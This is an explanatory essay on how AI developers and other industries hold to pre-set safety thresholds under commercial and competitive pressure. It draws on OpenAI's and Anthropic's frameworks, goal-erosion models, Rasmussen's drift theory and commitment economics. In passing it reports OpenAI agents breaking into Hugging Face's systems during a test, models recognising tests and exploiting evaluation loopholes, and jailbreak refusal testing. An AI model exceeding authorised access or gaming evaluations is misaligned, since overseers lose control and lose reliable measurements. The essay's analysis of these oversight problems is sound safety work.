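# How organisations hold to pre-set safety thresholds under competitive and commercial pressure

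## Safety thresholds and the pressures on them

A safety threshold is a limit that an organisation sets in advance. When a test result, risk estimate or other condition reaches that limit, the organisation must stop or add protection before continuing. Aviation and nuclear power have used such thresholds for decades. The companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models took up the idea in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy that September, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, followed in December. Most of these commitments are voluntary, and the companies compete to sell similar products.

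A safety threshold has four parts: a measured quantity, a set level of that quantity, an action required when the measurement reaches that level, and a person or body responsible for taking the action. A company that only promises to be careful with dangerous models has specified none of these. If a company publishes a level and an action but makes nobody responsible for the action, it can fail to act without any particular person having broken a promise.

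Landing an airliner gives a compact case. On the way down, the aircraft should be at the right speed and on the right path, with its flaps and wheels set. Airlines commonly have the crew check all this at a fixed height. If the approach is unstable at that point, the pilots must abandon the landing, climb away and try again, even if they think they could still get down safely. (How often crews obey is another matter.)

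The AI case comes from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which has two levels of capability threshold, High and Critical. The High threshold for biology and chemistry concerns the help a model can give a "novice", meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field.

| Part | Unstable landing (figures invented) | OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Speed at 1,000 feet above the runway | Help that the model gives a novice, beyond the tools available in 2021 |
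| Line | 15 knots above the target speed | Help that is meaningful and enables the novice to create a known biological or chemical threat |
| Action | Abandon the landing | Secure the model to the High standard, and add safeguards against misuse before outside release |
| Who acts | The pilots | OpenAI's leadership, on the advice of an internal safety group |

A pilot reads the speed off an instrument, whereas OpenAI has to infer a novice's chances of success from a collection of tests. Pilots also share the risk of their decisions because they are aboard the aircraft, but most of the people a released model might harm have no part in the decision to release it.

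A risk threshold directly limits the likelihood and severity of harm, whereas a capability threshold uses capability as a proxy for harm. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of risk thresholds from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Nobody can yet estimate AI risks with anything like that confidence. Koessler and her co-authors therefore advise developers to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They concede that it is unclear whether existing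 capability thresholds keep risk at an acceptable level.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a published document that sets a developer's thresholds and explains what happens when a model reaches them. The developer usually evaluates the model, compares the result with the threshold, adds safeguards, assesses the remaining risk, and decides how to proceed. OpenAI's handling of Astra, a model it prepared for release in the summer of 2026, illustrates each step for the Critical cybersecurity threshold. A model reaches this threshold if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

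Evaluation begins with automated tests. For each test, OpenAI sets in advance a score that would indicate the model may have reached a threshold. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request and give it the best available tools, because a determined attacker would do the same. OpenAI treats the result of any one round as a lower bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. The testers suspected that earlier exposure to the material had affected this score, so they built a new set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. While working through the new set, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws.

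OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company, judges whether a model has crossed the threshold. The panel reads a report on the test results and can either reach a conclusion or ask for deeper study, for instance by outside experts. Test scores alone do not settle the question, because the panel makes what OpenAI calls a holistic judgment on all the evidence. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and it paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so.

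OpenAI's staff next list the ways the severe harm could happen, match each with a safeguard, and choose a test method and pass mark for each safeguard. For Astra, they addressed two routes to harm: a malicious user using the model for an attack, and the model taking harmful actions that nobody authorised. They trained Astra to refuse more reliably. On a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help, it refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Other safeguards, including automatic monitors and limits on who could use the most advanced functions, had to handle the requests it failed to refuse.

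The panel then assesses the remaining risk by weighing the model's capability, the tested strength of the safeguards, and the risk already posed by other companies' models. The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, but does not specify how low its probability must be. This step and the comparison with the threshold depend most on judgment, so they are also where pressure can most affect the outcome.

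OpenAI's leadership makes the decision and can accept or reject the panel's recommendation. A committee of the board oversees the decision. If leadership refuses to approve release, the model goes back for more safeguards and another assessment. OpenAI judged the safeguards for Astra sufficient and announced that it would release the model soon.

The framework's duties at the Critical level apply even before release is considered. OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. In practice, it paused some work but continued other work. In July, during a test that did not involve Astra, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then paused some training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, before resuming smaller-scale work under tighter controls. It held back its largest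 planned training run until 28 August.

### Which developers have frameworks

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies committed to setting thresholds for severe risk. Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Large developers with published frameworks include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

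In September 2026, OpenAI judged Astra against the Critical threshold in the current version of its *Preparedness Framework*, version 2, dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is a companion document for legal duties in California and the European Union, and OpenAI describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation. In August 2026, the company said it would revise the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November, sets out protections for each stage, from research to internal use to external release.

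Anthropic revised its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) four times in less than five months, from version 3.0 on 24 February to version 3.4 on 8 July 2026. When holding a developer to a clause, it therefore helps to record the version and date as well as the wording.

### Commercial and competitive pressure

Commercial pressure on a decision comes from revenue, investors, customers and deadlines. Competitive pressure comes from what rivals have done or might do. The two usually occur together, but a company with no rivals would still have to meet its payroll, and a laboratory with no customers might still race to be first. They also call for different remedies. Proof that a rival was also holding back would ease competitive pressure but not commercial pressure.

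OpenAI's framework explicitly allows it to lower its safety requirements in an area if another developer releases a model at the High or Critical level in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the facts rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Developers are unlikely to publish a similar clause for a shortage of revenue, so commercial pressure has to act through the steps that require judgment, where its influence is harder to trace.

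In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI reported that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It said its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. It also expected Astra's safeguards to slow or stop some legitimate work by customers at launch.

These pressures are strongest after an organisation has set its threshold, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose that in January a developer estimates a 10% chance that its next model will reach the threshold. Reaching it would mean ten weeks of extra work on safeguards, at $20 million a week in lost sales, or $200 million in total. There is also a 50% chance that a rival launches during those weeks and permanently takes customers worth $300 million, which adds $150 million to the expected cost. In January, the expected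 cost of keeping to the threshold is therefore 10% of $350 million, or $35 million. By October the model has reached the threshold, and the expected cost is the full $350 million, though the danger is the same one the developer foresaw in January.

The money already spent on training adds to the pressure. It shouldn't count, because it is gone whatever the developer decides, but people find it hard to write off, a pattern known as escalation of commitment. A rival's launch that was only a forecast in January may also have a date by October. These pressures are a reason to set the threshold early. One argument Koessler and colleagues give for risk thresholds is that they may prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, though a threshold set in January can do that only if it still binds in October.

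### Four ways a threshold can fail

An organisation can ignore its threshold openly. Pilots may see that they are approaching too fast and land anyway, or a developer may report that its model has crossed the threshold and sell it without the required safeguards. This failure is the easiest for outsiders to recognise, if they can see the measurement.

An organisation can also appear to meet a threshold by measuring risk in a favourable way. A tester who wants a low score for dangerous capability can leave the model's refusals switched on, give it poor tools or stop after a few attempts. Koessler and her co-authors list the incentive to produce artificially low risk estimates among the arguments against risk thresholds. Scores can also be too low without anyone intending it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations,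 so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed.

A waiver exempts one case from a rule without changing the rule. Each waiver may be reasonable, but together they can become the actual policy, which is a problem. Safety frameworks tend to leave room for waivers. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety panel without amending the framework. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stronger safeguards that the company could not put in place immediately, Anthropic would reduce the interim risk to "acceptable levels" and would itself judge what was acceptable.

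Finally, an organisation can rewrite the threshold so that a result that would have required action no longer does. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the April 2025 revision of OpenAI's framework removed persuasion from the risks it covers. OpenAI said that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm and needed society-wide remedies. It kept other rules on political manipulation, but test results on persuasion can no longer trigger the framework's requirements.

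Some revisions to safety frameworks are clearly right. The people who drafted the early frameworks had never seen the models they would have to assess, and a developer that finds a test faulty or a threshold too loose should change it. A revision is justified when new evidence would have persuaded the same people to change the threshold before they knew which model the change would help. The opposite case is eroding goals, where an organisation closes the gap between its standard and its performance by lowering the standard.

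Outsiders find it hard to tell whether a company has changed a threshold for good reasons or let its standards slip, partly because the announcements read alike. Anthropic (2026) said its February rewrite would reinforce what had worked, improve the policy where necessary and make its decisions more transparent. Those may well have been the reasons, but a company whose standards were slipping would choose similar words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists two thresholds that had changed since the previous report, one for automating AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons, but most of the evidence for changing them is internal to the company. In *How to Say No to the Next AI Release*, Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025) made a broader complaint about Google, calling it "chilling" that the company alone had decided how to determine a threshold,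 whether a model had crossed it and what to do about it.

A single revision can also both tighten and loosen safety rules. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, by an outside critic of the developers, called the 2025 version "clearly better" than the old one but "totally inadequate". The changes that OpenAI promised in August 2026 are just as hard to classify from the announcement. Axios headlined its report *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), while the company described the changes as building on its framework and extending beyond it.

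Loosening a threshold just before a release is only limited evidence of erosion, because a developer also runs most of its tests and learns most about its own measurements in those weeks. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60% of eroding revisions and 30% of justified ones loosen a threshold shortly before a release. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely should, after seeing such a loosening, put the chance of erosion at two in three.

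## Predicting how a standard will slide towards results and rivals

A single revision of a threshold is weak evidence of erosion, but a series of revisions can show a direction. Organisations tend to move their standards towards their own past results and those of comparable organisations. Richard Cyert and James March modelled this tendency in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). Later researchers added a feedback loop in which a falling standard lowers performance, which then lowers the standard again.

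### Averaging the standard with results and rivals

Cyert and March's model concerns the aspiration level, meaning the result an organisation treats as good enough. As Luo and Shinkle (2024) set out the model, an organisation works out each new level from its past level, its own past results and the past results of comparable organisations. Each of these has a weight, which represents how much attention the organisation gives it. With weights a, b and c that add up to 1:

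next level = a × present level + b × own results + c × rivals' results

Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI developer aims to complete 100% of its planned safety tests before each release. Last time it completed 90%, while its rivals completed 70% of theirs. If the old target has a weight of 0.6 and the developer's and rivals' results have weights of 0.2 each, the next target is 60 + 18 + 14, or 92%. The developer's own shortfall of 10 points accounts for two of the eight points lost, and the rivals' shortfall of 30 points accounts for the other six.

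If results stay at 90% and 70%, the level falls to about 87% in the following round and eventually settles at 80%, halfway between the two. Giving the present level more weight only slows the fall. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the first step takes the level to 98% instead of 92%, but it still ends at 80%. The level stays at 100% only if the present level has all the weight. A fixed safety threshold is a promise to weight it that way, whereas OpenAI's clause on rivals with weaker safeguards gives rivals some weight under stated conditions.

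Rivals adjust their standards too. Suppose two developers both use weights of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and always finish five points short of their own standards. Both start with a standard of 100%, achieve 95% and lower the standard to 98%. Next time they achieve 93% and lower it to 96%. The standard keeps falling by two points a round, because each developer compares itself only with its own record and with a rival whose standard is falling at the same rate. The same arithmetic raises a standard when rivals do better, so comparison with rivals is harmful only when the rivals are less careful.

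Some evidence suggests that real organisations adjust in this way. *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, a study of field data from one company, found that the previous target and the gap between that target and results both affected the current target. Earlier studies under controlled conditions had found the same. However, a financial company's targets are not safety thresholds, and some tests on company data favour models that treat a firm's own history and its rivals' results as two separate reference points. The model predicts the direction of a slide better than its exact size.

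### Eroding goals over two years

The averaging model takes results as given. In practice, a lower standard also reduces the effort to improve results. This is the eroding-goals pattern, and a simple version needs two equations. S is the standard and P is performance, both measured in points:

monthly change in S = −(S − P)/τ

monthly change in P = (S − P)/σ − d

In the first equation, the organisation lowers its standard towards its performance at a speed set by τ (tau), which is measured in months. In the second, it works to bring performance back up to the standard at a speed set by σ (sigma), while a constant pressure d pushes performance down. The pressure might come from deadlines, or from budget cuts that leave less time for testing.

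Suppose, again with invented figures, that standard and performance both start at 100, pressure lowers performance by two points a month, σ is three months and τ is six months. The table compares this organisation with one that faces the same pressure but keeps its standard at 100.

| Month | Sliding standard | Performance under it | Gap | Performance under a fixed standard | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
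| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 6 | 97.3 | 93.5 | 3.8 | 94.8 | 5.2 |
| 12 | 93.3 | 89.3 | 4.0 | 94.1 | 5.9 |
| 24 | 85.3 | 81.3 | 4.0 | 94.0 | 6.0 |

Under the fixed standard, performance drops until the gap reaches six points. That gap prompts two points of repair a month (6/3), which offsets the pressure, so performance levels off at 94. Under the sliding standard, the gap stops growing at four points, which prompts only 1.3 points of repair a month. Performance therefore keeps falling by about 0.7 points a month, and the standard falls at the same rate.

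The sliding organisation's performance falls by eight points a year, but a manager who tracked only the gap would judge it the better of the two, because it misses its standard by four points and the other misses by six. The manager can avoid this mistake by still measuring against the original standard after the organisation has adopted a new one. Someone judging an AI developer can do the same by comparing each new model with both the threshold as first published and the current one.

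If the standard erodes more slowly, performance also falls more slowly, but it does not level off. With τ at 60 months instead of six, performance would still fall by about a tenth of a point every month. An outside anchor stops the fall. If a regulator pulls the standard back towards 100 as strongly as poor performance pulls it down, the standard settles at 94 and performance at 88, which is still worse than under a fixed standard.

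### Migration towards an accident

The equations don't explain where the pressure comes from or why people accept each step down. Rasmussen (1997), who had researched industrial safety in Denmark for decades, offered an answer to both questions in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. He pictured an organisation's daily work as a point moving within three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organisation goes out of business; beyond the second, staff have more work than they can manage; and beyond the third, operation is no longer safe.

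Rules never settle every detail of a job, so people try out different ways of doing it. Rasmussen compared these small variations to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers demand lower costs to avoid economic failure, and staff find methods that take less effort. These two steady pressures tend to move work towards the boundary of safe operation, and an accident may follow if the organisation crosses it and cannot get back.

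People often miss the danger because hazardous systems have several layers of protection, and breaking one usually has no visible effect while the others still work. Whether one person's shortcut is safe therefore depends on what shortcuts others have taken, perhaps in another department. At an AI developer, for example, testers might cut an evaluation short because they trust the safeguards, while the safeguards team relaxes because the evaluation found little danger.

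Rasmussen's main example is the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987. He traced the accident to decisions made separately in different parts of the work. Equipment added at the shipyard, overloaded lorries and too many passengers made the ship less stable. Managers moved it to a different port and put the crew under time pressure, and the docking procedure changed. Each decision made sense to the people responsible for it, but none of them could see the whole. Rasmussen argued that in such cases, removing the final error only postpones the accident until some other ordinary variation sets it off.

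He was sceptical of two common remedies. If an organisation adds a safety margin, people tend to adapt by working closer to the new limit. He suggested this had happened with radar on ships and anti-lock brakes in cars. A safety campaign can push work away from the boundary, but only while it lasts. He preferred to identify the boundary, make it visible to the people doing the work and let them learn to handle conditions near it. He thought working close to a known boundary could be safer than demanding a very large margin that wears away unpredictably under pressure.

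That advice depends on good measurement, and Rasmussen warned that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". *Rasmussen and practical drift*, a teaching page on the model, notes that the boundary of safe operation is usually fuzzy and can move. Accidents are also too rare to show where it lies. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, adds that many signals useful to software teams are shares of a total, which makes them hard to interpret. If safety work at a hypothetical company drops from 20% to 15% of staff time, the company may have cut safety work or may only have hired more people for something else. Ordinary anomaly detection can mistake the second, harmless change for growing risk.

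The evidence for migration comes largely from disasters. Rasmussen cited court reports on Bhopal, Flixborough, Zeebrugge and Chernobyl as evidence that organisations moved steadily towards an accident under cost pressure. Investigators rarely look as closely at organisations that bent their rules and had no accident. *Rasmussen and practical drift* quotes the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who has argued that as many departures from procedure may come before safe outcomes as before accidents. If so, finding such departures after a disaster does not prove that they caused it. Rasmussen's model explains well how a slide can happen unnoticed, but we cannot tell from disasters alone how often a slide ends in an accident.

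### Why safety programmes lose their force

Organisations know all this to some degree and set up safety programmes to resist it. Karen Marais and Nancy Leveson, later joined by Joseph Saleh, studied why these programmes often weaken. In *Archetypes for Organisational Safety*, Marais and Leveson describe recurring feedback patterns, which they call archetypes. Much of the trouble comes from a difference in timing. Marais (2005) points out in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that organisations measure performance over the short term but observe safety only indirectly and over the long term.

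Complacency is the clearest case. An organisation with many accidents brings in close oversight, and the accident rate falls. After some quiet years, people stop expecting accidents and start to see the oversight as an unnecessary expense. Managers then cut training and inspections. Risk rises, but the accident rate does not rise straight away, so the cuts seem harmless. When accidents return, few people connect them with cuts made years earlier.

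Something similar happened at NASA. After a fire killed an Apollo crew in 1967, it built one of the best safety programmes of its time. Once the space shuttle had finished its test flights, NASA declared it operational and reduced several of its safety organisations, believing that routine flights would need less checking. The commission that investigated the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986 described a "silent safety program". Engineers and managers had also come to accept more damage to the rocket joints than the design rules allowed, an example of normalisation of deviance.

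NASA's response to the Challenger accident illustrates another archetype, in which managers change the goals of a disappointing safety programme instead of improving its results. They are tempted to do this because safety improvements cost money at once and take years to show an effect, and they may not see it as a failure. NASA created a new safety office under an associate administrator and presented the change as one of its most significant improvements. Marais and Leveson report that many of the old weaknesses were evident again after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003.

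A less noticeable way to weaken a goal is to postpone its deadline. A developer that promises stronger security by June, then by September, then by the following spring can truthfully say it never dropped the promise, but its models have gone without the protection in the meantime. Someone checking a safety framework should therefore record each safeguard's due date as well as its description.

Incentives can also corrupt the measurements. If a company rewards the workers who report the fewest incidents, some of them will stop reporting, and the figures will improve even though the work has not. Protecting people who report can have the opposite effect. When the American aviation regulator gave pilots immunity from prosecution for reporting near-collisions, the number of reports tripled. After it withdrew the immunity, reports fell to about a sixth, with no evidence that flying had become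 that much safer.

The archetype closest to AI developers' situation concerns new technology. Advances improve performance, and better performance encourages further advances, but understanding of the risks grows more slowly. A standard can then weaken without anyone changing it, because a test designed for last year's system covers less of what the new one can do. Marais and Leveson recommend spending more on understanding new technology and on tools for studying complex systems.

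For the other patterns, Marais and Leveson advise monitoring risk directly, instead of waiting for the accident rate to change, and tying safety goals to standards or deadlines set and enforced from outside. An outside standard makes a lowered goal easier to see and harder to adopt, as the regulator did when it stopped the fall in the eroding-goals example. They call their archetypes preliminary. They illustrate the patterns with accidents but do not measure how common each one is, so the archetypes are more useful as a checklist than as a forecast.

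### Evidence from railways and drug companies

Two studies followed whole groups of companies over time instead of starting from a disaster. In *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, Dahlin and Baum (2007) analysed accident costs from 1975 to 2001 at Class 1 railroads, the large American freight railways. When a railway's accident rate differed from its aspiration level, it benefited less from its own operating and accident experience and more from the experience of other railways. Near its aspiration level, a railway tended to refine what it already did.

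This implies that a company that lowers its aspiration level to match its results returns to the position in which it learns least from others' accidents. This inference goes beyond the data, because the study shows that the gap between results and aspiration level affects learning, but not that railways let their aspiration levels slip.

In the second study, *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler looked at what happens after a serious error. They developed their theory from the Challenger and Columbia accidents, then tested it on all the companies that introduced approved drugs in the United States between 1997 and 2004. A serious error could be a drug withdrawn for safety reasons, a drug the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) refused to approve, or a new boxed warning, the prominent notice of serious risks on a drug's label.

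Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious error in those years, according to UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016). After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, which the researchers took as a sign of less attention to innovation. The companies also tested drugs more and published more articles connected with new clinical trials, which the researchers took as a sign of more attention to safety. Over time the extra caution faded and other priorities returned, which led to new errors. The researchers attribute the fading to staff turnover, complacency, reorganisations, investors and new executives.

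Polidoro said that no data point in the sample supported the idea that a company can be equally good at both goals. That is a strong claim to rest on patents and trials, which measure attention only indirectly. Some of the extra testing may also have been required for approval, because a company that the FDA has turned down often needs more trials before it can reapply. The later decline could then partly reflect the end of that work rather than a loss of caution. The study is good evidence that companies change their behaviour after a serious error, but weaker evidence that they change back because they forget it.

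Liu and Triantis turned the theory into a simulation in *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on “Serious” Errors*. In their model, attention to safety rises sharply after a serious error and otherwise gradually declines. Knowledge of how to prevent errors slowly follows attention up or down, and the chance of another error rises as knowledge falls. The organisation therefore swings between caution and risk. The model's safety threshold is the level of knowledge around which the chance of error changes most steeply, and where it was set had a lasting effect on safety.

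The swings in the simulation do not independently confirm the theory, because Liu and Triantis used no new data and assumed that only an error can restore lost attention. Regular drills, outside inspections or a regulator that demands proof of readiness can also restore it. The results do help to show that an organisation with such measures would have to restore attention about as fast as it loses it.

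Evidence from other industries is mixed. According to Liu and Triantis, studies of airlines, mining and space launches found that more severe failures led to more learning, and one study of launches found that lessons from failure faded more slowly than lessons from success. *Driven to Distraction* describes the evidence on whether organisations learn from failure as inconclusive and even conflicting. It argues that failures blamed on human error take up so much of an organisation's limited attention that they can hinder learning.

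### What the models leave out

None of these models accounts for someone who decides to lower the standard. Rasmussen described drift as an unintended by-product of many people adapting to pressure. *Rasmussen and practical drift* distinguishes this from a deliberate strategy of reaching an unpopular goal in steps small enough to escape opposition. The two can look identical from outside, because both produce a series of minor changes in the same direction.

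The case of the cruise ship Costa Concordia shows how hard it can be to distinguish drift from a deliberate choice. In 2012 its captain left the standard course to pass close to an Italian island, a practice known as a ship's salute. The ship struck the island and 32 people died. The same teaching page calls this drift, because such salutes had become commonplace. But it quotes a criminal suit alleging that the company's directors had "promoted and publicised" them as a marketing tool. If that is right, the company had chosen the risk, and a clearer view of the boundary would not have stopped it. Records of who proposed a change, and what they knew at the time, are better evidence of intent than the pattern of changes.

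The equations also assume steady pressure and gradual movement. *Going Solid* (Cook and Rasmussen, 2005) applies Rasmussen's model to patient safety and considers what happens when a system suddenly loses its slack. A hospital with a few empty beds can absorb a delay in one ward, but when every bed is full, the same delay affects every other ward at once. An AI developer could face a similarly sudden change if a rival launched a model unexpectedly, or if a single training run took its own model from well below a capability threshold to well above it. Neither event would be foreseeable from a monthly chart of the gap.

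Standards can also rise, often because of accidents. An averaging model can produce a rise if results or rivals improve, but it has no term for a disaster. *My Accident or Yours?*, also by Dahlin and Baum, identifies four ways in which railways learn from accidents. They can analyse their own accidents, copy what other railways did after theirs, adopt outside investigators' recommendations, or change because regulators step in after a pattern of accidents appears across the industry. The last two do not depend on a railway's own memory, so their effects may last longer than the caution that faded at the drug companies.

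Some departures from a written standard do not increase danger. The safety researcher Erik Hollnagel, also quoted in *Rasmussen and practical drift*, argues that variation in how people work is normally a "drift to success", as they gradually learn to handle uncertainty. The models predict which way pressure will push a standard, but they cannot show whether a particular change was a mistake.

If AI developers behave like the drug companies, OpenAI's caution will be strongest in the first months after the Hugging Face break-in and then weaken. This pattern suggests that the time to check whether its tighter controls still operate is after a long period without another incident, when they will seem least necessary.

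## Choosing how firm the commitment should be

An organisation that expects its caution to fade can restrict its own later choices. It can adopt a binding rule that requires it to stop whenever a result reaches the threshold. It can add an escape clause that lets it set the rule aside under stated conditions, usually with a penalty. Or it can rely on case-by-case judgment, in which managers weigh the test result alongside other factors.

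Most safety frameworks combine fixed limits, escape clauses and leaders' discretion. OpenAI's has fixed capability thresholds, an escape clause that applies if rivals have weaker safeguards, and leaders who judge whether the remaining risk is low enough. How firm such a policy is depends on what the people in charge would lose by breaking it.

### Time inconsistency

Relying on judgment has an advantage, because managers who decide later know more. But the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) how judgment can produce worse results than a fixed rule, even when the decision-maker is well informed and wants the right thing. The best plan to announce may no longer be the best plan to follow once other people have acted on it, a problem known as time inconsistency.

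"Rules Rather than Discretion" (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a government that wants nobody to build on a flood plain. The government announces that it will not pay for flood defences there. If people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But they can work out in advance that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be worth the money. So they build, and the government pays for the defences. It ends up with the result it wanted to avoid, even though each of its decisions was sensible at the time.

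A developer's promise to pause at a dangerous threshold has a similar structure. Early on, the promise attracts careful staff, reassures officials and may encourage rivals to promise the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many of the company's recruits had joined because of some responsible practice it was known for. The developer only has to pause later, when a model reaches the threshold. If it is free to reconsider at that point, it can keep much of the benefit without pausing. Outsiders who foresee this will trust the promise less from the start, even if this developer would have kept it.

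Kydland and Prescott recommended simple rules, so that everyone can see when they are broken, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested, for example, that a new rule might take effect only after two years. A developer that can rewrite its rule in a week is almost as free as one with no rule.

### An escape clause with a price

A rule without exceptions can do harm in unforeseen circumstances. Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) models this problem with a government that appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than it does. The government can overrule the banker but incurs a penalty for doing so. The best penalty is greater than zero but finite. In normal times it deters the government from overruling, so the banker acts independently. In a severe shock the government would accept the penalty, and the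 banker, knowing this, gives way just enough to avoid being overruled.

In Lohmann's model, nobody overrules the banker, but the possibility of being overruled affects what the banker does. Similarly, if leadership has never rejected a safety panel's advice, the panel may be independent, or it may have learned to recommend what leadership will accept.

In an example with invented figures, a release brings benefit B and harm H, but the team deciding whether to release sees only half the harm. Overriding the rule carries a penalty of 40, so the team overrides it and releases if B − H/2 is greater than 40.

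- **A harmful release.** B is 100 and H is 150. The team sees harm of 75 and a gain of 25, so judgment alone would lead it to release a model that does 50 more harm than good. Since 25 is less than 40, the rule holds.
- **A valuable release.** B is 200 and H is 100. The team sees a gain of 150, pays the cost and rightly releases.
- **A modest release.** B is 60 and H is 40. The team sees a gain of 40, which does not exceed the cost, so the rule blocks a release worth 20.

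The next table shows how other override costs would change these decisions. The last column gives the total true value of the released models, before subtracting override costs.

| Override cost | Harmful release (−50) | Valuable release (+100) | Modest release (+20) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (judgment alone) | Released | Released | Released | 70 |
| 30 | Blocked | Released | Released | 120 |
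| 40 | Blocked | Released | Blocked | 100 |
| 150 or more | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | 0 |

An override cost below 25 changes nothing. At 30 it happens to produce the right decision every time, and at 150 the rule is binding, so it blocks even the valuable release.

The type of penalty for an override also matters. If it is pure waste, such as an idle month, two overrides at 30 each use up 60 of the 120, and the organisation would have done better with no rule. A better penalty either produces something useful, such as an outside review or extra safeguards, or hurts the decision-makers without hurting the public, such as a lost bonus.

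A flat override cost is also too weak when the possible harm is greatest. The team overlooks half the harm, so the ideal cost is H/2, and a cost of 40 is right only when H is 80. If B is 600 and H is 1,000, the team expects a gain of 100, which exceeds 40, so it overrides the rule and causes a net loss of 400. The cost should therefore rise with the severity of the possible harm, which someone outside the team should estimate. For the worst harms, a binding rule may be simpler.

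### Personal rules and lapses

No court enforces a voluntary policy, so much of the penalty for breaking it has to come from lost trust. Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole explained in *Willpower and Personal Rules* (2004) how a person can keep a rule that nobody else enforces. People do not remember exactly how strong a past temptation was, so they judge their own willpower by what they did. A dieter who lapses once has evidence of a weak will and sees less point in further restraint. Fear of setting that precedent helps the dieter avoid the first lapse.

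The theory is about individuals, but a company's employees also have to judge its resolve from its conduct. Imagine that they see an 80% chance that their company is firm and would keep a safety rule under pressure 95% of the time. Otherwise it is weak and would keep the rule half the time. If the company keeps the rule once, their confidence that it is firm rises from 80% to 88%. If it breaks the rule once, their confidence falls to 29%, and they now see a 63% chance that the rule will survive the next test, down from 86%. (These figures are invented too.)

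Bénabou and Tirole also described the opposite danger, that someone afraid of setting any precedent may follow a rule too rigidly, as a miser or workaholic does. A clear exception written in advance reduces this danger. If a firm company and a weak one would both use the exception in the same circumstances, employees learn little from its use about which one they work for. A weak company will claim a vague exception more often than a firm one, so employees can still take its use as a sign of weakness.

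### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2025

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began close to the binding end of this range and moved away from it. The first version, published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the safeguards each would require, called AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The research organisation GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" unless its safeguards kept risk "below acceptable levels".

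The pause commitment was less absolute than many people thought. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the later changes from inside Anthropic, pointed out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He added that the text had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers were not keeping similar ones.

Anthropic's policy came to rely more on judgment well before 2026. Version 2.0, of October 2024, replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic reasoned that fixed tests might miss new risks or be too cautious, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. Under the earlier policy, a model that could copy itself and operate independently automatically required stronger safeguards. Under version 2.0, this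 ability led to further evaluation instead, because Anthropic had concluded that the ability, at the level first chosen, did not justify those safeguards. The new version also added a threshold for models that could significantly speed up AI research.

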